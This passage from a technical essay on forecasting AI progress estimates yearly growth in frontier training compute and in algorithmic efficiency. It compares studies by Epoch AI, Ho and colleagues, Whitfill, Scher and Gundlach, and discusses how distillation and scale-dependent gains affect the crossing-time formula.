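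Widths also refer to the compute of final runs, so leaving out experiments causes no error as long as gC leaves them out too. Experiments help produce algorithmic progress, so their effect is included in gA. However, total R&D compute spending and final-run compute can move in opposite directions. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI's R&D spending on compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, while the compute used for its flagship's final run probably fell.

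Leaving out reinforcement learning is a more serious mistake. Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Then they found ways to make reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. By one estimate, post-training compute could now grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, a developer's post-training compute would rise from 1 unit to 100 in eight months. If pretraining stayed at 100 units, the total would grow from 101 to 200 units, which is 0.30 OOMs, or 0.45 OOMs a year.

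A forecaster who counts only pretraining sees no compute growth in this example. The models still improve, and researchers usually credit algorithms with whatever improvement compute doesn't explain, so the missing 0.45 OOMs a year end up in gA. The sum gC + gA is still correct, so the crossing time for a fixed-recipe width is too. But if the forecaster takes gC from a source that includes reinforcement learning and gA from one that leaves it out, they count the same growth twice. For a dated-model gap, the gap and the growth rate have to include the same training stages.

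Synthetic data raises the same problem, but here it is harder to fix. If a large model writes the training data for a small one, the small model looks very efficient unless its total includes some of the large model's compute. Epoch AI asks whether that compute should be included but doesn't settle the question. One large model can supply data to many smaller ones, so there is no obvious way to divide its compute among them.

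### Frontier runs in 2025 and 2026

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is roughly 1,700 times the compute used to train GPT-3 five years earlier, a growth rate of 4.3 times a year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok 4's predecessor, Grok-3, as the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP.

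Training compute grew much more slowly for the best models than for the largest. Epoch AI estimates that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than 3 times its compute, which implies growth of at most 1.6 times, or 0.19 OOMs, a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more but wasn't clearly better than its rivals. Capabilities still rose, and on Epoch AI's index they rose faster after reasoning models appeared. Since a crossing time refers to the best available AI, the trend in the largest runs overstates gC for these years.

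One cause of the pause was a shortage of chips. Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. Continuing the pattern of earlier GPT models would have meant a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which needs at least 200,000 chips for months, and OpenAI also needed chips to serve users and run experiments. The other cause was that post-training had become a more efficient way to improve a model. Epoch AI's rough estimate is that reasoning techniques let developers cut pretraining compute tenfold without losing performance. Both causes looked temporary. Epoch AI thought post-training could keep up its pace for little more than a year before it used as much compute as pretraining.

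It is hard to tell whether the largest runs are back on trend in late 2026, because the leading companies don't publish their training compute. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, urged them to release this figure for each model. Data was already missing for earlier models, and Epoch AI had compute values for only 44 of the 70 notable base models from 2023. Epoch AI also estimates compute from benchmark scores, but those estimates can't help separate compute growth from algorithmic progress, because they already assume a relation between compute and capability.

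OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, called it OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. GPT-4 reportedly used about 25,000 older chips, each about an eighth as fast. If the two runs were equally long and efficient, GPT-6 Astra used roughly 32 times GPT-4's compute, or about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Over three and a half years, that is growth of 2.7 times a year. If OpenAI also used 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chips' speed, the rate is 3.3. A rate of 4.0 would also require the run to have been twice as long.

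This guess suggests that training compute has grown by a factor closer to 4 than 5 each year since GPT-4, and possibly by less than 4. But it covers only one company, and another developer may have trained a larger model, so it doesn't overturn Epoch AI's trend.

The hardware for bigger training runs exists. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data center in December 2025 could do about 70 runs the size of GPT-4's in the 90 to 100 days that the original took. Those runs would total 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, three times the compute used to train Grok 4, and Lee expected a site more than twice as powerful by the end of 2026. Developers could therefore catch up with the trend quickly if they devoted a whole site to one model.

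### Chip sales and inference capacity

Other growth rates for AI hardware are easy to mistake for gC. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year (0.40 OOMs) since 2024, down from a factor of about 6 in 2023, according to Epoch AI. The world's stock of AI computing power has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year (0.52 OOMs) since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Most of those chips never train a frontier model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute for all purposes at the end of 2025.

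Inference, which means running a finished model for its users, has its own growth rate. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* measured how much work the world's chips could do when running AI agents. The 4.6× result happens to be close to gC, but it reflects improvements in memory and in communication between chips that don't add operations to a training run. Raw computing capacity grew only 2.6× over the same year.

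The stock of chips limits gC in the long run. If the stock grows 3.3 times a year and training runs get 1.4 times longer each year, the largest run's compute can grow 4.6 times a year on a constant share of the world's chips. Once runs stop getting longer, it can grow only 3.3 times a year on that share. If chip sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, the stock's growth will eventually slow to that rate. Frontier developers could outpace the stock for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth of spending on compute at 4 times a year for Anthropic and 3 times for OpenAI.

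### A usable range for gC

Physical training compute for the largest language models since 2020 has grown by a factor of about 4 to 5 a year, so gC is 0.60 to 0.70 OOMs per year, with a midpoint of 0.65. For a crossing that begins in late 2026, 0.60 is the safer choice, and a forecaster who expects training runs to stop getting longer soon could reasonably use 0.55.

Fourfold annual growth from Grok 4 implies a run of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026 and 8 × 10²⁷ by mid-2027. If estimates for the largest models stay near 10²⁷ through 2027, the range is too high. OpenAI's next cluster is a more direct sign of growth. PC Gamer reports plans for 400,000 chips, and using all of them for one run within a year of Astra would be fourfold growth, even without a longer run or faster chips.

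Limits on money and electrical power could also end the trend. Epoch AI calculated that growth of 4.6 times a year until 2030 would require a single cluster costing about $200 billion, so a plateau in spending on the largest sites would be a warning sign that growth may slow. Epoch AI estimates that the power planned for single campuses would support runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. From 10²⁷ FLOP at the end of 2026, compute would have to grow 4.2 times a year to reach the top of that range by the end of 2030, but only 1.8 times a year to reach the bottom.

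A developer may also hold back a training run for safety reasons. The newsletter Last Week in AI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had done this with its largest planned frontier run after Astra reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity risk. A six-month halt would hardly change a trend fitted over six years, but it would be a sizable part of a crossing that may take only two or three years.

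## How fast algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed

The other rate in the formula, gA, is harder to measure than gC. Outsiders can estimate a training run's compute from its chips and duration, but they can't look up how much compute the same model would have needed with last year's methods. Researchers have to infer that from models that differ in size, date and developer all at once. The usual figure, a threefold gain in efficiency each year, comes from a 2024 study of language models. Other estimates range from less than twofold to about 60-fold a year.

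### The 2024 study of language models

Ho and colleagues (2024) started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and its training data:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other two terms shrink as N and D grow, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly they shrink.

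This equation describes a single set of methods. To let methods improve, the study put effective parameters and effective data in place of N and D:

N(effective) = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))

D(effective) = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the calendar year, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the yearly rates at which better methods get more out of each parameter and each word of text, respectively. If b is 0.69, for example, training on a given amount of text is as effective as training on twice that amount was a year earlier, because e^0.69 is about 2.

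The team collected more than 400 models that researchers had tested on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. For 231 of them, it had the loss, date, number of parameters and amount of data that the equation needs. It then tried about 90 versions of the equation. To compare them, it repeatedly left out one model, fitted the equation to the rest and checked how well the result predicted the one left out. The preferred version accounted for about 91 percent of the variation in the models left out. It has no E term, because the data weren't enough to estimate E precisely and the estimated rate of progress was about the same without it.

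The fit gives one doubling time for effective parameters and another for effective data. Since compute is roughly proportional to N × D, the two growth rates add, and the doubling times combine like this:

T(compute) = 1 / (1/T(parameters) + 1/T(data))

For instance, if effective parameters doubled every 28 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8.4 months. The study's median estimate is also 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At the median rate, effective compute grows by a factor of 2.7 a year (2 to the power of 12/8.4), or 0.43 OOMs, which most people round up to 3, or 0.48 OOMs. The interval is equivalent to a factor of 1.8 to 6.3 a year, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives as roughly 2 to 6.

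The central estimate changed little when the team calculated it differently. Pooling the ten best versions of the equation gave a doubling time of 7.8 months. The team also calculated how long better methods take to reduce the loss as much as doubling the compute would, and got 8.6 months. The uncertainty interval changed more. The pooled interval runs from 1.5 to 17.6 months, and a doubling every 1.5 months would be a factor of 256 a year. In the Epoch AI essay that explains software progress, Anson Ho, one of the study's two lead authors, later reported an interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year from updated data, with the same central estimate of 3 times a year.

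Forecasters use this rate for years after 2023, when the study's data end, so it matters whether progress was speeding up. To test this, the team let the rate change once, at the start of a year, and tried each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after the change every time, but the difference was large only for 2017. This is weak evidence that progress sped up, though the team had too little data to rule out a modest acceleration.

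Progress also came in jumps, which a smooth curve doesn't show. The study estimates that the transformer helped as much as multiplying compute by 7.2 (interval 3.3 to 46), which equals nearly two years of average progress. A crossing that takes only two or three years could include one such jump or none, so progress in that period might differ greatly from even a correct long-run average.

The study covers only pretraining and measures only how well models predict text. It leaves out fine-tuning, prompts that make a model reason step by step, and search. It also can't separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data. Because developers increased compute and improved their methods at the same time, it is hard to tell from the fit which of the two reduced the loss.

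### Whitfill's criticism

The last problem may be serious. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out that the study's equation assumes everyone who trains a model in a given year has equally good methods. Under that assumption, a university lab in 2025 would have had algorithms as good as Anthropic's. But developers' methods differ in quality, and developers choose how much data and compute to use partly based on how well their methods work. The fit doesn't measure these differences, so it attributes their effects to other factors.

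The error can make the estimate of algorithmic progress too low or too high. Developers with the most data may also have the best algorithms. The fit then attributes all of their models' success to data, which overstates the value of data and makes the estimate too low. Alternatively, a developer with excellent algorithms may beat its rivals with a modest amount of data and see no reason to use more. Data then looks less useful than it is, and the estimate is too high.

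Whitfill tested the size of the error by simulating losses for the study's dataset sizes and dates, with a true rate of progress of 45 percent a year. The fit gave 16.5 percent when dataset size and algorithm quality had a correlation of 0.5, and 93 percent when the correlation was −0.5. These figures depend on how much he assumed developers differ, so they show only that the error could be large.

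The 2024 study's fit to real data may overestimate the rate of algorithmic progress, which is calculated by dividing the yearly improvement credited to the date by the exponent β. The fit gave a β of about 0.04, but experiments that change the amount of data while keeping the algorithms fixed give about 0.37. If the experimental value is right, the estimated rate is about nine times too large.

The factor of nine applies to the logarithmic rate, gA, and would cut it from 0.48 to 0.05 OOMs a year. Compute needs would then fall by a factor of about 1.13 a year (the ninth root of 3). Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues (2024) attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their dataset.

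In his Epoch AI essay, Ho concedes that the criticism is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still believes that efficiency improves several-fold each year, because different methods all give fast rates. This answers only part of the objection, because most of those methods also rely on historical models whose developers chose how much compute to use, so they could share the same bias.

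*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides better evidence because it allows for differences between developers. It relates the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a test with questions from many subjects, to each model's training compute, release period and developer. Each major developer has its own term in the equation, so a lasting advantage in methods no longer distorts the estimate.

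The progress that all developers shared was equivalent to using 7.5 times more compute between the first period, centered on April 2023, and the last, centered on November 2024, or about 3.5 times more each year. On a mathematics test, the gain was 11-fold, or about 4.4 times a year. Both rates are far above 1.13.

The study confirms that developers differ greatly in efficiency. Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times more efficiently than those of small developers, while DeepSeek's were only 2.3 times more efficient. Developers of larger models also tended to be less efficient, which would make the 2024 estimate too high, but this result wasn't statistically significant. Some bias could remain because efficiency also varies widely among a single developer's models, and developers may take that into account when deciding how much compute to give each model.

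Experiments avoid the problem. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach used the records of a public contest in which entrants train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 as quickly as possible. They all use the same eight chips and the same data, and must reach the same loss, so a bigger budget can't be mistaken for a better algorithm. Measured from GPT-2's release in 2019, the winning methods have become about 1.6 times more efficient each year. Gundlach estimates that counting better training data raises this to about 2.2 times.

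These rates are probably too low for large models because the contest misses methods whose benefits grow with scale, which were important in Gundlach's earlier experiments, although some winning tricks work only at the size used in the contest. The results make a rate of 1.13 look implausible. They also suggest that a rate of 3 requires gains from large-scale training or post-training, since the rate for a small model trained on fixed data is lower.

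### The least compute for a given score

Aaron Scher used a more direct method, without a scaling law, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He chose a level of capability and tracked the least training compute any model had used to reach it. He measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages ten benchmarks, and took most of his compute figures from Epoch AI.

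For each multiple of five on the index, Scher listed the models that reached the score with less compute than any model before them. He drew a best-fit line through the logarithm of their compute against their release dates. The slope is the number of orders of magnitude by which the compute requirement fell each year. At a score of 20, for instance, GPT-4 set the first record in March 2023, and seven other models had lowered it by July 2025. The line for that score shows the requirement falling by a factor of 8.6 a year.

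Twelve scores had enough models for a line, and their slopes ranged from 2.1 to about 30,000 times a year. Scher gives three summary figures:

- The median slope is 16 times a year.
- The weighted mean is 57 times a year, which he rounds to 60. He averaged the slopes in OOMs, gave more weight to scores at which many models had set a new record for low compute and ignored scores of 50 and above.
- His overall guess for the following year is 20 times, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200. It also takes account of other studies.

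Most of the gap between the median of 16 and the weighted mean of 57 comes from one score, 45 points, where the line falls by a factor of 30,000 a year. Leaving that score out lowers the weighted mean to about 25. The median is the better summary of these data because it barely depends on any one extreme slope.

The line at 45 points is steep because it covers less than seven months. xAI's Grok 3 reached the score first, in February 2025. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with far less compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. xAI had used much more compute than the best methods of the time required, so the difference doesn't mean that algorithms improved by an order of magnitude in a week. Grok 3 only partly explains the steepness, since the line still falls by a factor of more than 3,000 a year without it.

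Adding models with less certain compute estimates, such as Grok 4, gives even stranger results. At 50 points, the slope through three models released within about two months implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.65 × 10¹⁶ a year. The median across all scores rises from 16 to 70 times a year. Ho's Epoch AI essay illustrates this with GPT-5, which performed about as well as Grok 4, came out roughly a month later and used around a fifth of the compute. A fivefold saving every month for a year would reduce compute by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

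The estimate also depends on the score chosen. *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, an earlier Epoch AI paper on image recognition, found that such estimates can differ by about a factor of ten depending on the benchmark and threshold. The method is also sensitive to errors in the compute data. Because it picks out the models with the lowest compute estimates, one bad underestimate can set the trend. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a reduction of about 200 times a year, mainly because of a couple of such errors.

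Another difficulty is that the scores include the benefits of post-training, while the compute figures mostly leave out the compute it used. Scher thinks post-training took less than 10 percent as much compute as pretraining for the vast majority of these models, so including it would change little. Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer. Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B, and the newer model scored higher with a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed would fall by a factor of about 40 a year. But the newer model writes much longer answers, which made it more expensive to run.

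One critic argued in the post's comments that slopes this scattered show the method is unreliable, and that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks. Scher predicted that the compute needed for a score of 65 would fall 20-fold by September 2026, and the critic's prediction was fairly close, at about 13-fold. The critic also agreed that 3 times a year is too low for this kind of progress.

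Scher calls this catch-up progress, because it measures the fall in the compute developers need to match a level that someone has already reached. Developers can achieve part of this reduction by training on the stronger model's output. A rate of 16 or 60 therefore doesn't measure how fast better methods improve the best model, which is the rate gA stands for in the crossing-time formula.

### Estimates from task length, single models and judgment

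*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* measures AI capability by the length of the tasks AI can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Ho's essay lists the paper's estimate of algorithmic progress as a factor of 3 a year, with an interval of 2 to 40. The central figure agrees with the 2024 study, which used a very different measure of capability. The top of the interval is again more than ten times the central figure.

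Ho also compares two models that took about the same compute to train. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, an earlier version of MMLU-Pro. The scores of other GPT models give a rough estimate of how much more compute GPT-3 would have needed to do as well. Over the five years between the two models, this works out to a 2- to 5-fold reduction in compute each year. The estimate is loose, because those rates compound to a total reduction of anywhere from about 30-fold to 3,000-fold. It is also too high if OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b partly on a larger model's output.

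Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the rate of algorithmic progress was about 4 times a year. In 2020, his team had estimated 1.68. People inside a leading company can see methods that outsiders can't, but Amodei's description of these gains includes running models more efficiently on the hardware. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes suspects that this leads to double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and connecting them lowers their speed from 60 to 40 percent of peak. If the company's engineers restore it to 60 percent, that may look like a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. But physical compute already includes the extra operations, so a forecaster who adds this gain to gA counts it twice.

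Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training language models, thinks that core learning algorithms, apart from the transformer itself, have improved by less than a factor of ten since 2018. That is about 30 percent a year, not counting gains from better data. He checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 seven years later at about one six-hundredth of the cost. He guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, more efficient use of hardware for 2.5, better algorithms for 5 and better data for 8. Algorithms and data together give a factor of 40, or 1.7 times a year, which is close to Gundlach's results for models of similar size.

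Eli Lifland writes in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* that most estimates have the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falling by a factor of 2.5 to 3.5 a year. His own best guess is a factor of about 6.3, largely because post-training has added gains not included in those estimates. Ho and colleagues (2025) combined many benchmarks into one scale and found a similar rate, a factor of 6 a year.

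### Ho's best guess and the role of post-training

Ho reviewed this literature for Epoch AI in February 2026 and estimated that algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. The estimate covers all training compute, including post-training. Ho says the number might change from day to day, and is more confident that the rate is "several times a year" than in any particular value.

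The main reason to estimate more than 3-fold progress a year is that post-training has improved a lot since the period the 2024 study covers. Ho's survey includes an estimate that early reasoning models' gains on some science and mathematics benchmarks were equivalent to using about ten times more compute. It also cites Anthropic's informal figure of 3-fold a year for post-training. If pretraining and post-training each improved 3-fold a year and their gains multiplied, the total would be 9-fold a year, close to Ho's guess. But Anthropic gave no reasoning for its figure, and developers publish too little about post-training compute to work out a reliable trend.

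A rate of 10 would also mean that DeepSeek-V3's methods were about a million times more efficient than those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds this hard to explain by changes in model design and thinks that most of the gain may come from better data. Progress may also have sped up recently, in which case 10 might be right for a forecast that starts in 2026 but too high for the whole period since GPT-2.

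### The estimates side by side

Estimates from the second half of 2026 haven't settled the question. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pooled four earlier estimates, including the 2024 study and one for computer vision, to get a rate for his model of whether AI research could accelerate itself. The result was about 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. This figure suits his purpose better than a forecaster's, because it gives most weight to the compute needed to run a model at a given level of performance, whereas gA refers to the compute needed to train one. *The Closing Window* (2026), an August paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites a range of 3 to 60.

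| Source | Method | Stage covered | Factor per year | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Scaling law fitted to 231 models | Pretraining | 2.7, usually rounded to 3 (1.8 to 6.3; 1.5 to 64 with updated data) | 0.43 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Many benchmarks on one scale | Mostly pretraining | 6 (2 to 50) | 0.78 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Statistical model of task length | Mostly pretraining | 3 (2 to 40) | 0.48 |
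| Mertens and colleagues | Regression that allows for differences between developers | Pretraining compute, scores of finished models | 3.5 | 0.54 |
| Gundlach | Training contest at fixed model size | Pretraining of small models | 1.6 (2.2 with better data) | 0.20 (0.34) |
| Scher, median | Least compute for a given score | Pretraining compute, scores of finished models | 16 | 1.21 |
| Scher, weighted mean | Least compute for a given score | Pretraining compute, scores of finished models | 57 | 1.76 |
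| Scher, overall guess | Judgment | Pretraining and post-training | 20 (2 to 200) | 1.30 |
| gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3, in Ho's Epoch AI essay | Two models with equal compute | Pretraining compute, scores of finished models | 2 to 5 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| Amodei, quoted by Byrnes | Judgment | Not stated; includes efficient use of hardware | 4 | 0.60 |
| Lifland | Judgment | Pretraining and post-training | 6.3 | 0.80 |
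| Ho's 2026 best guess, for Epoch AI | Judgment | Pretraining and post-training | 10 (2 to 50) | 1.00 |
| Tadepalli | Four estimates pooled | Mostly running models | 2.5 (1.5 to 7.5) | 0.40 |

The rows are less independent than they look, because Tadepalli's pool contains the 2024 study, Ho worked on several of the estimates, and most of the judgments draw on the same literature. Much of the spread arises because the estimates measure different things. Estimates for pretraining mostly fall between a factor of 2 and a factor of 6 a year, and guesses that fully count post-training range from 6 to 20. The highest figures are for catching up with an existing model.

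### A usable value for gA

The usual factor of 3 per year is a rounded estimate of how quickly pretraining became more efficient between 2012 and 2023, measured by how well models predict text. It is probably too low for training as a whole in 2026, because it leaves out post-training, which has become a major source of improvement. Measuring text prediction may also miss the benefit of data that developers choose to improve particular skills.

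It may also be too high, since Whitfill's argument and the results from small models could each lower it. No published estimate avoids both the bias in historical data and the limits of small experiments.

A forecaster can reasonably keep a factor of 3 a year (0.48 OOMs) as a cautious central value for gA, with a range from 2 to 10 (0.30 to 1.00 OOMs). The low end is close to the results for small models, and the high end is Ho's best guess. The true rate for all of training is more likely to be above 3 than below it. At a factor of 10 a year, better methods would add more to effective compute than growth in physical compute does, since gC is only about 0.65 OOMs a year.

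Ho's 10 belongs with a gC and a width that include post-training compute, because it is the efficiency gain left over after counting all training compute. Scher's figures leave out most post-training compute, so adding them to a gC that includes it would count some of that compute twice.

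## Which efficiency gains speed up a crossing at the frontier

In the crossing-time formula, gA is the distance that better methods move the best available model each year along the curve used to measure the width. Many published efficiency gains are a different quantity. A new method can reach last year's capability with a tenth of the compute without improving this year's best model. Including that gain in gA makes the estimated crossing time too short.

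### Catching up and advancing

Suppose the best model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A tenfold catch-up gain lets another developer match it with 10²⁵ FLOP. A tenfold gain at the frontier lets a developer use 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model that would have taken 10²⁷ with the old methods. If a method works equally well at every scale, the first gain implies the second, so researchers can measure either one. But some methods only work when a better model already exists, so they help developers catch up without advancing the frontier.

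The clearest case is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". Those outputs hold more information than ordinary text, because at each position the teacher gives a probability for every possible word, while the text contains only one word. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, used this method to shrink Google's language model BERT. Their student had 40 percent fewer parameters, ran 60 percent faster, and kept 97 percent of BERT's performance on a set of nine language tests, scoring 77.0 against 79.5.

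Ho's essay for Epoch AI puts the student's training compute at 3 percent of BERT's, a saving of about 1.5 OOMs. That may overstate the saving. Sanh and colleagues trained the student on 8 chips for about 90 hours, or 720 chip-hours, and compared this with RoBERTa, a later version of BERT that took 1,024 similar chips a full day. The student's total is 3 percent of RoBERTa's, and the original BERT used much less compute than RoBERTa.

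The saving adds nothing to gA, whatever its exact size, because the student performed worse than its teacher and couldn't have existed without it. The student began with half of BERT's layers copied into it, and it scored 3.7 points lower when it started from random values instead. Ho's essay makes the general point that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but doesn't produce higher ones from another 10²⁵ FLOP.

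Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation was more efficient than ordinary training only while the student's compute stayed below a threshold that rises with the student's size. With enough data or compute, ordinary training did at least as well. If a developer would have to train a teacher for just one student, it is more efficient to train the student directly. Students sometimes outperformed their teachers, but distillation helps least at the frontier, where a developer has a lot of compute and no stronger model to use as a teacher.

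Developers may still use distillation in building their best models. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled its reasoning model o3 from the larger GPT-4.5. If so, adding GPT-4.5's compute to o3's total lowers the estimated efficiency gain and raises the estimated growth in physical compute.

### Gains that grow with the training run

Some methods improve the best model but help large training runs much more than small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* while trying to explain the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues (2024) had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

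"On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" reports ablations, experiments that change one component of a model at a time to measure its contribution. The experiments used a small Transformer and covered activation functions, normalization, optimizers, learning-rate schedules and ways of encoding word order. Most of these changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. All the changes together, including the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older design that processes text one word at a time, gave a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for better data and two other untested improvements raises the total to about 76, which is 290 times smaller than the roughly 22,000-fold gain estimated for 2012 to 2023.

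The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes, all with fewer than 30 million parameters. For both designs, the loss followed a power law:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

C is training compute, and 1.9 is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer improves faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal shows how many times more compute the LSTM needs to match a Transformer trained with C:

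m ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) = C^0.39

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Improvements to the Transformer since 2017 made almost no difference to the scaling exponent.

Gundlach and colleagues identify one other change whose benefit depends on scale. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on making models larger. With 100 times as much compute, a developer who followed this advice would use 29 times as many parameters but only 3.5 times as much data. The 2022 study of the Chinchilla model showed that both should grow about equally, so roughly tenfold each. Following the 2020 advice wastes little compute in small runs and more in very large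 ones.

Extrapolated to about 10²² FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, the efficiency gain from switching from LSTMs to early Transformers is 352-fold. The Chinchilla correction multiplies this by 3.7, and everything else multiplies it by another 2.6. The total gain is 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year since 2012 (0.32 OOMs a year). The Transformer and Chinchilla gains, which both depend on scale, make up 88 percent of the total in log terms. In a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same innovations might improve efficiency only 20-fold.

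The estimate extrapolates from LSTM runs that used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP to a 2023 budget more than 100,000 times larger. If the difference between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, with the results at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. The team ran no experiments on data or post-training. The direction of the result is more certain than its size, since an earlier study of speech models also found that Transformers scale better than LSTMs.

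### Matching the gain to the reference recipe

Gundlach and colleagues use mixture-of-experts models to show that measured progress depends on the reference recipe. A mixture-of-experts model activates only some of its parameters for each piece of text, while a dense model uses all of them. If developers trained the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with 4.1 times more compute and never improved their methods, its advantage over an LSTM would grow by about 63 percent a year, because the LSTM falls further behind at each new scale. Its advantage over a dense Transformer would stay at a factor of 2, so that comparison would show no progress.

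Both results are correct, but they use different widths for the human skill range. An LSTM gains less from each extra OOM of compute, so it needs more OOMs to cross the same range. In this example, compute grows by 0.61 OOMs a year and the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows by 0.21, for a total of 0.82. A range that is 2.0 OOMs wide for a dense Transformer is therefore 2.0 × 0.82 / 0.61 = 2.7 OOMs wide for an LSTM.

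| Width | Growth in effective compute | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 OOMs, dense Transformer | 0.61, against a dense Transformer | 3.3 years, correct |
| 2.7 OOMs, LSTM | 0.82, against an LSTM | 3.3 years, correct |
| 2.0 OOMs, dense Transformer | 0.82, against an LSTM | 2.4 years, 26 percent too short |

A width based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 comes from modern Transformers, so it needs a gA that measures progress relative to a modern Transformer. The usual factor of 3 a year isn't quite the right measure, because it covers 2012 to 2023 and includes the switch from LSTMs. The changes that Gundlach and colleagues treat as independent of scale come to a factor of 2.6 by 2023, or only 17 percent (0.07 OOMs) a year over the six years since the Transformer appeared. This rate is only part of gA because it excludes data and post-training, but it suggests that new model designs contribute much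 less than the factor of 3 implies.

New designs may contribute somewhat more than this, because mixture-of-experts models probably gain from scale too. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) found that their advantage over dense models grows with compute, and predicted that it could exceed a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites another estimate, a factor of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. The forecaster should count this growing advantage if the width comes from dense models, but not if it comes from mixture-of-experts models, since their recipe already includes it.

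Gains that depend on scale keep arriving as long as compute grows. A forecaster who wants to allow for a slowdown can split gA in two:

gA = gN + s × gC

Here gN is the progress from newly discovered methods at a fixed training budget, and s is how many OOMs of efficiency each extra OOM of compute adds, relative to the reference recipe. In the LSTM example, gN is zero and s is about 0.35. If compute growth halves, the second term halves immediately, and if the largest training run stops growing, only gN remains.

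Using figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach study, Forethought calculates that efficiency relative to an LSTM doubled about every 7 months while compute grew. With training runs fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have doubled about every 13 months, and nearly all of that slower progress comes from the switch to Transformers. A compute stall could also reduce gN, because a method that helps only in large runs shows little benefit in a small test.

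Scale dependence doesn't explain all of the recent progress, however. Ho thinks better data is a more likely explanation for why capabilities rose in 2025 with little growth in training compute.

### Better training data

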